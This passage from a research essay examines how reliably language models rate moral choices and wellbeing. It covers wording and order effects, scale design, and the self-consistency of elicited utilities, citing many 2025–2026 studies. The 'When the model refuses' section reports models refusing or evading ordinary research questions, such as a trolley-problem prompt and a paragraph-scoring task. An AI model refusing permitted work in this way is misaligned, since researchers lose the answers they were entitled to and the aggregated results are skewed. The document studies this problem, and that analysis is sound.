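A gap that isn't statistically significant can also be larger than one that is. Mistral Medium 3 was 0.39 points from the human average on the scale, which wasn't significant, and 0.28 points away in open-ended answers, which was. So it is too strong to say that models "matched people" on the scale. Still, the format clearly mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.14 points above the human average on the scale to 0.60 below it in open-ended answers, and Llama 4 Maverick went from 0.24 above to 0.85 above. The average gap across all the models, ignoring direction,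 was 0.22 points on the scale and 0.44 in open-ended answers.

### When the model refuses

A model's refusals can be mistaken for a moral view. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* retested this with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. With the original prompt, only 14 percent of GPT-4o's replies were in favor of pulling the lever, but 69 percent were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the question changed from "Should I pull the lever?" to whether pulling it was morally permissible, 99 percent of GPT-4o's replies were yes.

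Those are different questions, because an act can be permissible without being advisable. But a version that kept "Should I" and described the scenario, instead of only naming it, produced 100 percent, so the advice-seeking phrase alone can't explain the refusals. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-4o mini said yes every time to the original prompt, though it doesn't reason before answering either.

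In the re-test, GPT-4o's share of yes answers also fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, with the same prompt and dated snapshot. OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model, so using the same snapshot doesn't guarantee that the system being tested stays the same.

If a model refuses to rate an action's effect on someone, a machine that adds up the ratings can make the wrong decision. Suppose the model rates cancelling the Saturday shift at +5 for Ana but refuses to rate it for Ben, whose rating would have been -6. If the machine counts the missing rating as 0, it gets a total of +5 instead of -1 and cancels the shift. Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If they are more common for grave subjects such as abuse or suicide, leaving them out will make the most harmful actions look better than they are.

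When a model refuses to give a rating, researchers can press it for an answer or try another model. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed up refusals with a standard prompt asking the model to choose from the available options. This produces an answer, but to a different prompt from the one used for the other ratings. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 for scoring the paragraphs, but it refused more than half the time, so they used GPT-4.1.

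### When the facts change

Other tests change details that ought to affect the answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models whether to break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, in 302 dilemmas. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. To keep wording and order from distorting the results, they averaged over three forms of the question, two orders and ten runs. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to favor breaking the rule.

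A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas also found shifts, but in a different pattern. People's answers shifted most when the victim was a relative (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8 points), which was the change that shifted most models the furthest. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift in the same way as people did.

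A wellbeing rating shouldn't always shift the way human judgments do. A hostage suffers just as much whoever's relative they are, so changing the relationship shouldn't change the rating of the harm to the hostage. Vivid detail should change that rating only if it adds information about the suffering.

### Whether people do any better

People's moral judgments also shift with wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that professional philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't make them less susceptible. But the average effect of wording may be small. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites a meta-analysis that put the effect of positive or negative wording at 0.22 standard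 deviations.

These results are hard to compare with the models' results. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes a typical human experiment, in which people judge two dilemmas in a row and their first answer affects their second. A model that gets each dilemma in a new session can't show this effect. Its order effects come from the order of the options within one question.

Most human studies have also shown each wording to a different group. If a new wording raises half the people's ratings by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the group averages will be equal and hide the instability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that measuring this instability properly requires showing both wordings to the same people.

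A fair comparison would ask people and models to rate the same actions, using the same two versions of each question. It would also repeat some questions unchanged to measure the random error in each group's ratings, and report how many points the ratings moved. The study by Jung and colleagues comes closest to this for rewording, but its participants answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers. For reversed options, it collected no human data and relied on earlier research in which people's answers hardly changed.

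On this evidence, rewording affects many models about as much as it affects people, but most models do worse than people on yes-or-no questions. Cheung told 404 Media that the models' yes-no bias was surprising because people don't show it. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled whether order affects models more than people. Even if models were only as unstable as people, the instability would be worse in a machine that sends one prompt to one model for every decision, because it would make the same error each time, while different people's errors partly cancel in a group.

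### Averaging over prompts

The usual remedy is to write several paraphrases, present any options in both orders, and average the answers. If the errors of different wordings are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the result is

p²/m + s²/(m × n)

where p is the standard deviation of the error from wording, s is the standard deviation of the random error in one run, m is the number of wordings and n is the number of runs of each. With p = 1.4 and s = 0.7, a designer who can afford 16 answers does best to use 16 wordings once each.

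| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.39 |

Real paraphrases resemble each other, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two wordings' errors is 0.3, averaging over even an unlimited number of wordings only reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1.4 to 1.4 × √0.3, or 0.77. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase means the same thing, because the average of the ratings for "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" isn't an answer to either question.

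Averaging over both orders doesn't fully correct for a model's pull toward one position. A model that always picks the first option averages exactly 50 percent, which looks like a tie but contains no information about the options. A weaker pull still distorts the measured strength of a preference. In the example with d = 1 and b = 2, the average of 95 and 27 percent is 61 percent, but without the pull the model would choose the option 73 percent of the time. Averaging the log-odds gives the right answer only if the pull is equally strong in both orders.

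Averaging can also make answers look more consistent than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all six sets of wrongs, four of the five models produced nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 rankings that went into it. Averaging can still be useful for estimation, since the average of several weighings needn't equal any one of them. But the six sets contained different wrongs, so this average also combined answers about different facts. A machine should average only over versions of the same case, and keep the spread between versions as a measure of its uncertainty.

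Averaging over paraphrases does not remove an error that all of them share. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose whom to save in a medical emergency and picked the young 57 percent of the time. When the user added a sentence saying they preferred to save the old, that figure rose to between 63 and 78 percent. It rose with the original sentence and with all ten rewordings of it.

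## Changing the numeric scale

Changing the numeric scale affects sums of ratings more than it affects rankings. A scale that compresses large benefits more than small ones keeps them in the same order, but it can change which option has the larger total, as the compressed ratings in the first section showed.

Multiplying every rating by the same positive number never changes which option has the larger total. Adding the same amount to every rating can change this only if the options affect different numbers of people.

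A model's ratings can stretch or shift when researchers change the scale's range, its number of steps, the labels on particular numbers, the position of zero or the direction of the numbers. To compare scales, researchers convert each rating to a fraction of the scale by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the scale's length. A 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a 4 on a scale from -10 to +10 both become 0.7. If the scale made no difference, a model's converted ratings would match across scales, apart from random error and rounding.

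### Range and steps

The number of steps on a scale limits how much more one benefit can count than another. With whole numbers from 0 to 10, the largest benefit can count at most ten times as much as the smallest one above 0. If a model gives 10 to saving a life and 1 to curing a mild headache, eleven cured headaches add up to more than one saved life. On a scale from 0 to 100, it could take 101 cured headaches. Fractions remove the limit in principle, provided the model uses them. A benefit too small for the first step above 0 is rated 0, and the total is still 0 if a million people receive it.

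*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. Twelve graduate students and six models (all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the same 150 items on each scale, with fractions allowed. These were general grading tasks unrelated to wellbeing, such as judging how similar two sentences were, how toxic a text was, or how good a summary was. The last column below shows the average gap between the models' mean score and the people's, as a share of the scale.

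| Scale | Reliability among people (ICC) | Reliability among models (ICC) | Human-model agreement (ICC) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0-10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0-100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and models agreed most on the 0-5 scale and least on the 0-10 scale. The reliability figures are high partly because they describe the average of a panel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.944 for the average of six models corresponds to about 0.74 for one model.

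In the task closest to a wellbeing rating, raters read a moral dilemma and a decision, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy soldier, and rated how good the decision was. Agreement was 0.891 on a 0-5 scale, 0.843 on 0-10 and 0.857 on 0-100. But agreement was highest on 0-10 for chatbot replies and on 0-100 for sentence similarity.

The poor result for 0-10 may have more to do with the people than with the models, which agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others. Reliability fell from 0.904 on 0-5 to 0.836 on 0-10 among the six men but hardly changed among the six women. With only six men, one or two who used the 0-10 scale differently could account for much of the drop. Li and colleagues also reran two of the models at four temperatures. In those eight comparisons, 0-10 never came first, but 0-100 came last in three. This is fairly weak evidence for choosing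 0-5, and such a short scale makes the headache problem worse if the model uses only whole numbers.

Newer models are still sensitive to the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved ratings by an average of about a tenth of the scale's length, which would be 2 points on a scale from -10 to +10. It also moved about 20 percent of the texts into a different third of the scale. Some of this must be random error, and some must be rounding, since a model can't answer 0.7 on a scale with only three whole numbers.

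### Favorite numbers and labels

Models seem biased towards certain numbers, whatever the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to maths problems, coding tasks and chat requests on 13 ranges. On a scale from 0 to 5, its most common grade was the maximum. On a deliberately awkward range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases. Because 7.0 is only 80 percent of the way up that range, answers that had received full marks on the 0 to 5 scale lost a fifth of their score.

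A range of 6.2 to 7.2 is unlikely to be used for wellbeing ratings, but switching between ordinary ranges also shifted grades. Switching from 0-5 to 0-100 moved 24 percent of the grades for following instructions by more than a tenth of the scale. Stronger models' grades generally shifted less. When Kim and colleagues switched from 0-5 to another unusual range, 99 percent of grades from the small model Llama 3.1 8B shifted by more than a tenth of the scale, compared with 13 percent from GPT-5.4 and 5 percent from Qwen3.7-Plus.

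Telling the model which answers should get the top score reduced the shifts. On the 6.2-7.2 range, an instruction to give the top score to any fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of large shifts from 65 to 3 percent for one set of maths problems, but only from 97 to 72 percent for chat replies. The difference may be because "fully correct" is much clearer than "excellent". If so, a label that names an event, such as "+10 means saving a healthy young adult's life", would help more than one such as "+10 means an extremely good effect".

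More detailed instructions don't necessarily make ratings less sensitive to the numeric scale. Jo and colleagues added rubrics that broke each quality into parts and had the models score every part first, but this sensitivity barely changed. The prompts labelled the ends and middle of the scale both with and without the rubrics, which mainly added detail about what to look for in a text.

### The place of zero

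Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to the scale. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 29 to 40 percent of texts moved to a different third, compared with 8 to 10 percent for sentiment. Sentiment runs from negative through neutral to positive, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. On a scale from -5 to +5, a harmless comment should therefore get -5, but the models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic". Because 0 is halfway up the scale, these comments looked moderately toxic after conversion.

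People also respond to minus signs. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that used two scales with the same verbal labels at the ends. People chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from -5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. They took 0 to mean the absence of a quality and -5 to mean its opposite.

A wellbeing rating covers both help and harm, so a scale with 0 in the middle suits it. A scale for harm alone should start at 0. The riskiest choice is probably a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 means no effect, because a model that gives 0 to an action with no effect has rated it as the worst possible harm.

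### Reversing the numbers

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) reversed what the numbers meant, whereas the reversed lists in the previous section changed only the order of the options. They gave six small, openly available models a Norwegian questionnaire about moral values, with answers from 1 to 6. Each model answered once with 1 as the lowest answer and once with 1 as the highest. The researchers then subtracted the reversed answers from 7 to put them back on the original scale. They calculated each answer from the probabilities of the six digits, so random sampling did not affect the results.

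Two extra items served as attention checks, one calling for a low answer and the other for a high one. Three models failed these checks even with the scale in its normal direction. Qwen3-8B had a 99 percent chance of passing in the normal direction but only about 30 percent in the reversed one, so its answers probably depended more on the digits than on their labels.

The other two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, passed in both directions, but their answers still shifted. The study measured how far each model's moral profile was from the average of 1,282 Norwegians, using a squared distance that gives less weight to differences where people vary a lot. Reversing the numbers cut this distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B.

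Andersen and Dichas report the average of the two directions for these models, which gives a score that doesn't depend on which direction a researcher chose. They don't claim that the average is more accurate than either run. They couldn't tell which direction came closer to a model's actual profile, since a result closer to Norwegians' isn't necessarily closer to that profile.

As in the Greatest Good Benchmark, a lean toward high digits cancels out in the average if it is equally strong in both directions of the scale. Suppose instead that a model's unbiased answer is 4 and the model leans toward high digits by half a point, but only in the normal direction. The two results are then 4.5 and 4, so their average is a quarter of a point too high.

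Averaging also can't correct the ratings of a model that ignores the labels, since a model that always answers 5 would average 3.5 on every item. The study therefore averages ratings only from models that passed the attention check both ways.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale also moved the average answers of models built on Phi-3-mini by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers therefore used each direction for half of the answers. Phi-3-mini is a small model, and larger models might be less affected.

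Andersen and Dichas also tried showing all the items at once instead of one per prompt. Only Gemma 4 gave usable answers in both directions, and only for 27 of the 32 items in one direction and 19 in the other. The three Qwen models gave no usable answers, so the study left these results out.

### When the scale runs out

Any scale with a maximum can give the same rating to benefits of very different sizes. Suppose a coastguard has one boat and sends it wherever a model's ratings add up to the higher total. Going north would save one swimmer, which the model rates at 10 out of 10, and get a stranded tourist home in time for dinner, which it rates at 1. Going south would save a hundred ferry passengers, which the model also rates at 10 because the scale goes no higher. The total is 11 for north and 10 for south, so the boat goes north.

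Asking about one person at a time fixes this case, because ratings of 10 for each of a hundred passengers add up to 1,000. It doesn't help when the differences are within a single life. If a year of agony and forty years of agony are both rated -10, the machine will spare two people a year of agony each rather than spare one person forty years of it.

Grades do crowd at the top of the scale. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade answers from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum 78.9 percent of the time. Many of those answers may have deserved full marks, but you can't tell from the grades which were better. A longer scale made little difference. The average grade for chat replies was 97 percent of the maximum on the 0-5 scale and 93 percent on the 0-100 scale.

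Removing the top of the scale would avoid the ceiling, but an experiment with people shows how this can go wrong. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied punitive damages, the extra money that American juries can make a company pay as punishment. They recruited 899 people from voter rolls in Texas and showed each of them ten cases in which a product had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was from 0 to 6, another rated how much punishment it deserved from 0 to 6, and a third set the damages in dollars. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a less technical account of the experiment.

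The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median. Across the 28 versions of the cases, the medians from two independent sets of juries correlated at 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. Sunstein writes in *The outrage heuristic* (2024) that groups that rated a case at 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

Dollars have a zero but no maximum, and people had no guide to how much money a given level of outrage was worth. Psychologists call the missing reference point a modulus. Without one, people choose their own. If one person gives a case 200 and another gives it 10, they may well give a worse case 500 and 25. Both think the worse case is two and a half times as bad, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

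A machine could use either person's numbers, as long as the unit stayed the same between ratings. If the unit changes and the machine gets 200 for the first case and 25 for the second, the milder case looks eight times as bad as the other. This could happen if a designer mixes models, or if one model uses a different unit in each session.

The obvious remedy is to give the model a reference point, or modulus, for example by telling it that losing a finger counts as -100 and that it should rate everything else in proportion. Sunstein reports that people agree much more about how bright lights are or how loud noises are once they have a modulus. A designer would have to check whether this also works for a model's wellbeing ratings.

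Reference cases may also improve scales that have a maximum. When people in the damages experiment judged a case by itself, their ratings were closer to the middle of the scale. When they saw other cases too, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. A model that rates each action in a new session also has nothing to compare it with, unless the designer puts the same few examples in every prompt.

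Another approach is to collect ratings on a scale with a maximum and convert them afterwards. Sunstein and colleagues fitted a formula that turned punishment ratings into dollars. In the typical case, juries that set dollar amounts directly missed the whole sample's median award by more than twice as much as juries whose ratings were converted. A similar formula could make saving a life count for far more than eleven headaches, although someone would have to decide how much more. But it would still give the same value to saving one life and saving a hundred if the model had rated both at 10.

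## Whether different questions reveal one utility function

Suppose a model rates action A at 6 and action B at 7 when it judges them separately. It should answer about 1 when asked how much better B is than A on the same scale. If it answers 3 or -2, no single utility function can reproduce all three answers, so the model isn't self-consistent.

Self-consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that thought broken legs were pleasant could be perfectly self-consistent about it.

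A model's answers to different questions can also agree on which outcome is better but disagree on how much better it is. The size of the difference matters when adding up ratings, but most studies have tested only whether the answers agree on which outcome is better.

### Asking for prices in two ways

The most direct test of magnitudes uses dollar values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's priorities, for example that a traveller cared mainly about low fares, and then asked what flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that person. This resembles a wellbeing rating because the model estimates a benefit to somebody else, but the study covers only consumer goods.

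An item question named one item without a price and asked for the most the person would pay for it. A pair question showed two offers, each an item with a price, and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good. A positive answer means the second offer is the better deal, because it could cost more and still be as good as the first.

To connect the two types of question, the researchers assumed that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. In an invented example, a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and at most $500 for flight B, which costs $350. Buying A would leave the traveller $100 better off and buying B would leave them $150 better off, so B is the better offer by $50. But when asked the pair question, the model answers -$20, meaning that B would have to be $20 cheaper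 to match A. The two results differ by $70 and imply different choices of flight.

Ford and colleagues call the gap between these two estimates P2. It is an item-versus-pair test, and it compares

pair answer and (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

The path test uses only pair questions. If B is better than A by $50 and C is better than B by $30, then C should be better than A by $80. The test compares the direct answer about A and C with the sum of the other two answers.

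The researchers also looked for the utility function that best fit all the answers at once, using whatever item values made the average squared error smallest. In the invented case, these values are about $423 for flight A and $477 for flight B, which miss the two item answers by $23 each. They also imply that B is better by about $3, which misses the pair answer of -$20 by $23. The typical size of the contradiction is therefore $23.

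Even a self-consistent model would show some misfit because of random error. To allow for this, Ford and colleagues created 2,000 artificial sets of answers for each group of questions, each based on a single utility function and varying as much from run to run as the real answers. They checked how often the artificial answers fitted as badly as the real ones.

### What the audit found

Each of the six models answered 300 questions, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs, 15 times each. The questions fell into nine groups, one for each combination of a type of good and a description of the person. The researchers tested whether a model's answers within each group came from one utility function. They rejected this in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B.

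In the table, a test fails if the gap between the two estimates is too large to attribute to random error, using a 95 percent confidence interval. A reversed choice means the item answers clearly favored one offer and the pair answer clearly favored the other. The misfit is the typical error of the closest utility function, as a share of the average price.

| Model | Item-versus-pair tests failed | Choices reversed | Path tests failed | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels |
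|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

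The item-versus-pair tests failed often, but reversals were much rarer. With 48 comparisons per model, a reversal rate of 12.5 percent is six reversals and 2.1 percent is one. A machine that only had to pick the better of two offers would usually have picked the same one either way, but one that added the dollar amounts across many people would have been affected by every failure, including those that didn't reverse a choice.

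Qwen had the largest misfit of the six models for both flights and hotels, even though it failed the fewest tests. Its answers varied more from run to run, which made its contradictions harder to tell apart from random error. A designer who chose a model by its number of failed tests would therefore favor models with noisier answers.

The hotel questions were a harder test than the flight questions, so the poor hotel figures are not enough to conclude that models understand hotels worse than flights. There were only three hotel rooms, rated half a star, 2.8 stars and five stars, so fitting a utility function meant adjusting three values to match 23 answers, compared with 19 values and 38 answers for flights. The design also paired every room with every price, which produced offers such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

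The models did worse on the path test when a comparison was broken into more steps. In a small extra experiment, the researchers divided four simple changes, such as a gradual increase in an apartment's floor area, into as many as 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with 16. For GPT-5.5, it grew from 6 to 12 percent. These figures are rough because they come from only four changes, but they suggest a problem for any designer who wants to rate a ten-year illness by asking how much worse each extra month makes it and adding up the answers.

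These results have other limitations. Each type of question had only one wording, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording rather than the type of question. The method also assumes that a dollar matters equally however much the person has already spent, which isn't true of someone on a tight budget. And the researchers collected no answers from people, who are also inconsistent, including with themselves over time. So the study doesn't show whether the models contradict themselves more than people do, or which type of question comes closer to what a person would want.

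### Ratings against comparisons

Contradictions also turn up when no money is involved. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had models judge the quality of chatbot replies by scoring each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the scores and the comparisons conflicted in 23.3 percent of cases.

Part of this comes from the short scale. Wang and colleagues count it as a conflict when two replies get the same score but the model prefers one of them in a direct comparison. On a five-point scale this will happen often, even to a model with perfectly consistent preferences, because replies that differ slightly in quality get rounded to the same score. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the share of conflicts fell to 14.9 percent. Rounding therefore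 explains some of the conflicts in this older model, but many remained.

### Votes on cleaner rivers

The water-quality study is closer to the questions a utilitarian machine would face, because it concerns a public benefit. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey that Vossler and colleagues had used with American households. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would clean up rivers and lakes in return for a yearly tax for five years.

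The researchers combined three sizes of improvement with three regions to make nine policies. They asked about each policy at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000, ten times each. They took the value of a policy to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

Nobody knows the right value of a clean river, so the tests check only whether the answers change in sensible ways. Support should fall as the tax rises, a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much as one that delivers less, and a richer household should be willing to pay more.

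Two small or older models failed the price test. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round of questions, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes less often as the price of cleaning up somebody else's rivers rose, but they voted to clean up the household's own rivers almost regardless of price. Only the two newest models voted yes less often as the price rose in both cases. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 percent of the time.

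The models mostly passed the tests of scope. They valued larger improvements at least as much as the smaller ones they contained, with one small exception that could be due to chance. They also valued the household's own rivers more than distant ones in all 33 comparisons that could be scored. But when the policy covered a region about 25 times larger that included the household's own rivers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the part near home in five of eight comparisons. For instance, at an income of $35,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one improvement at $1,620 when it covered only the local rivers and $919 when it covered the entire region. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored.

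In 69 comparisons, no model's value for a policy fell as income rose. This evidence is limited because the highest tax level tested was $3,000, and many values at the highest income were above that. The test couldn't have shown a fall in those cases.

The models' votes were also inconsistent with the amounts they stated. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models for the maximum tax the household should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200, yet both models kept voting yes at $3,000. The household in the earlier round was also richer, with an income of $100,000, so the stated maximums should have been higher than the votes implied.

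One possible cause is a bias towards "yes". The prompt always listed No before Yes, and the researchers didn't test the reverse. If such a bias caused the flat results, the stated maximums are probably the better guide to those models. But the maximums were unstable too, since letting the models reason before giving a figure multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

### Passing every test and still being far off

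Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed all the tests of price, scope and income that could be scored. But at an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times people's, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. For a modest improvement to local rivers, the human average was $316 a year, compared with $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison is approximate because the people lived near river systems of different sizes.

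If a model overvalued everything by a factor of four, a machine that used only the model's values would still make the right choices. But if the model overvalued only some things, the machine might clean up a river when the same people would have gained more from a new clinic.

The two models' dollar values also rose too steeply with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1 percent increase in income raised their values by 1.0 to 2.2 percent, while studies of people usually find an increase well below 1 percent. At the models' rates, a household earning $75,000 would value the same river at roughly two to five times as much as one earning $35,000. Adding up these amounts would therefore favor rivers near richer people. Dollars are convenient for testing consistency, but a utilitarian would have to adjust the amounts because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor household than for a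 rich one.

Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass their tests by following a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Its answers would then be coherent even though it had not weighed the benefits of clean water.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

A different line of research reaches a more favorable result. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models chose which they would prefer, and the researchers fitted a utility function to the choices. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

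chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability, using the bell curve. If both variances are 1, a gap of 1 between the averages means the model picks the better outcome 76 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 92 percent. The formula fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the same method, and its fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. As one would expect, saving more members of the same nationality, religion or animal species nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

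However, these utilities predicted little beyond the choices. The researchers had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply told to try hard, judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to write better.

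This matters less for wellbeing ratings, because a model used to measure wellbeing doesn't have to work harder for good outcomes. It would matter if the fitted utilities failed to predict other *judgments*, but the paper cites an earlier study in which models' preferences were consistent with the advice they gave about donations.

### Making an outcome better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether choices this predictable also stay consistent when an outcome improves. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a model should become more likely, or at least no less likely, to choose it over any given alternative.

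On average, models chose each better version more often than the last against the same alternative in only 59.5 percent of cases. Yet when they compared two versions directly, they agreed about which was better 97 percent of the time. A model might pick version 5 over version 4 and still choose version 4 more often against the same alternative. The researchers could also predict held-out choices well, so the inconsistency wasn't due to random answers.

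The test is strict. If a model chose version 4 in 10 of 20 trials and version 5 in 9, the whole series of seven would fail. Most of the curves rose overall, and a line that never dipped fitted them closely. But the strict score is still relevant, because a dip in the wrong place could make a machine prefer the lesser of two benefits.

Reasoning before answering helped more than size did. It raised the share of GPT-5.4's curves that never dipped from 41 to 59 percent, and that of its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80 percent. However, GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

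### Rankings that go round in a circle

A ranking must be transitive. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A has to be worse than C. If a model instead judges C to be worse than A, the three form a cycle, and no numbers can represent its answers, since each number would have to be larger than the next in the cycle.

Wasson and colleagues, whose test of moral values showed how much the order of two options matters, designed it mainly to look for such cycles. As before, each of the five models compared seven wrongs with one another, in six sets and two orders, which makes 60 sets of choices in all. Wasson and colleagues held the choices to three standards:

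- In 60 percent of the sets, a single ranking matched the option the model was more likely to choose in every pair.
- In 13 percent, a single ranking matched and the model chose in line with it at least 90 percent of the time in every pair.
- In 22 percent, the choices could have come from a model that drew one of several rankings at random each time.

A model can meet the basic standard but fail the last one. Suppose it always judges A to be worse than B, and B to be worse than C. Then every ranking it could be drawing from ranks A as worse than C, so it should always judge them that way. If it does so only half the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its choices.

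GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

These results seem to clash with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found that fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triads of outcomes formed cycles in the largest models. Much of the difference lies in how the two studies count. A set of seven wrongs contains 35 triads, and one cycle is enough to spoil the set. If each triad had a 1 percent chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, 30 percent of the sets would fail. That is not far below the 40 percent that did. (The triads aren't really independent, because they share comparisons, so the true rate of cycles in the moral test is probably higher than this suggests.)

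The wrongs in each set were also about equally severe, while the 500 outcomes included many easy comparisons. Both people and models are more likely to produce cycles when the options are nearly tied. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which studies how models decide who should get help first, reports that earlier studies found cycles were common, especially in weaker models. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

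### Why a good ranking isn't enough

A model can rank options consistently and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. Suppose it answers that B is better than A by 10 points, C is better than B by 10 points, and C is better than A by 5 points. All three answers fit the same ranking, but the first two imply that C is better than A by 20 points. The path test would detect this contradiction, but a test of transitivity would not.

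Even a ranking without contradictions doesn't determine how much worse one harm is than another. A headache, a broken leg and a death could be scored at -1, -2 and -3, or at -1, -50 and -10,000, and every choice between two of these harms would be the same. But if the scores are added up, four headaches are worse than a death on the first set and not on the second. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences fix a utility function only "up to monotonic transformations", which means that any change to the scores that keeps their order fits the preferences equally well.

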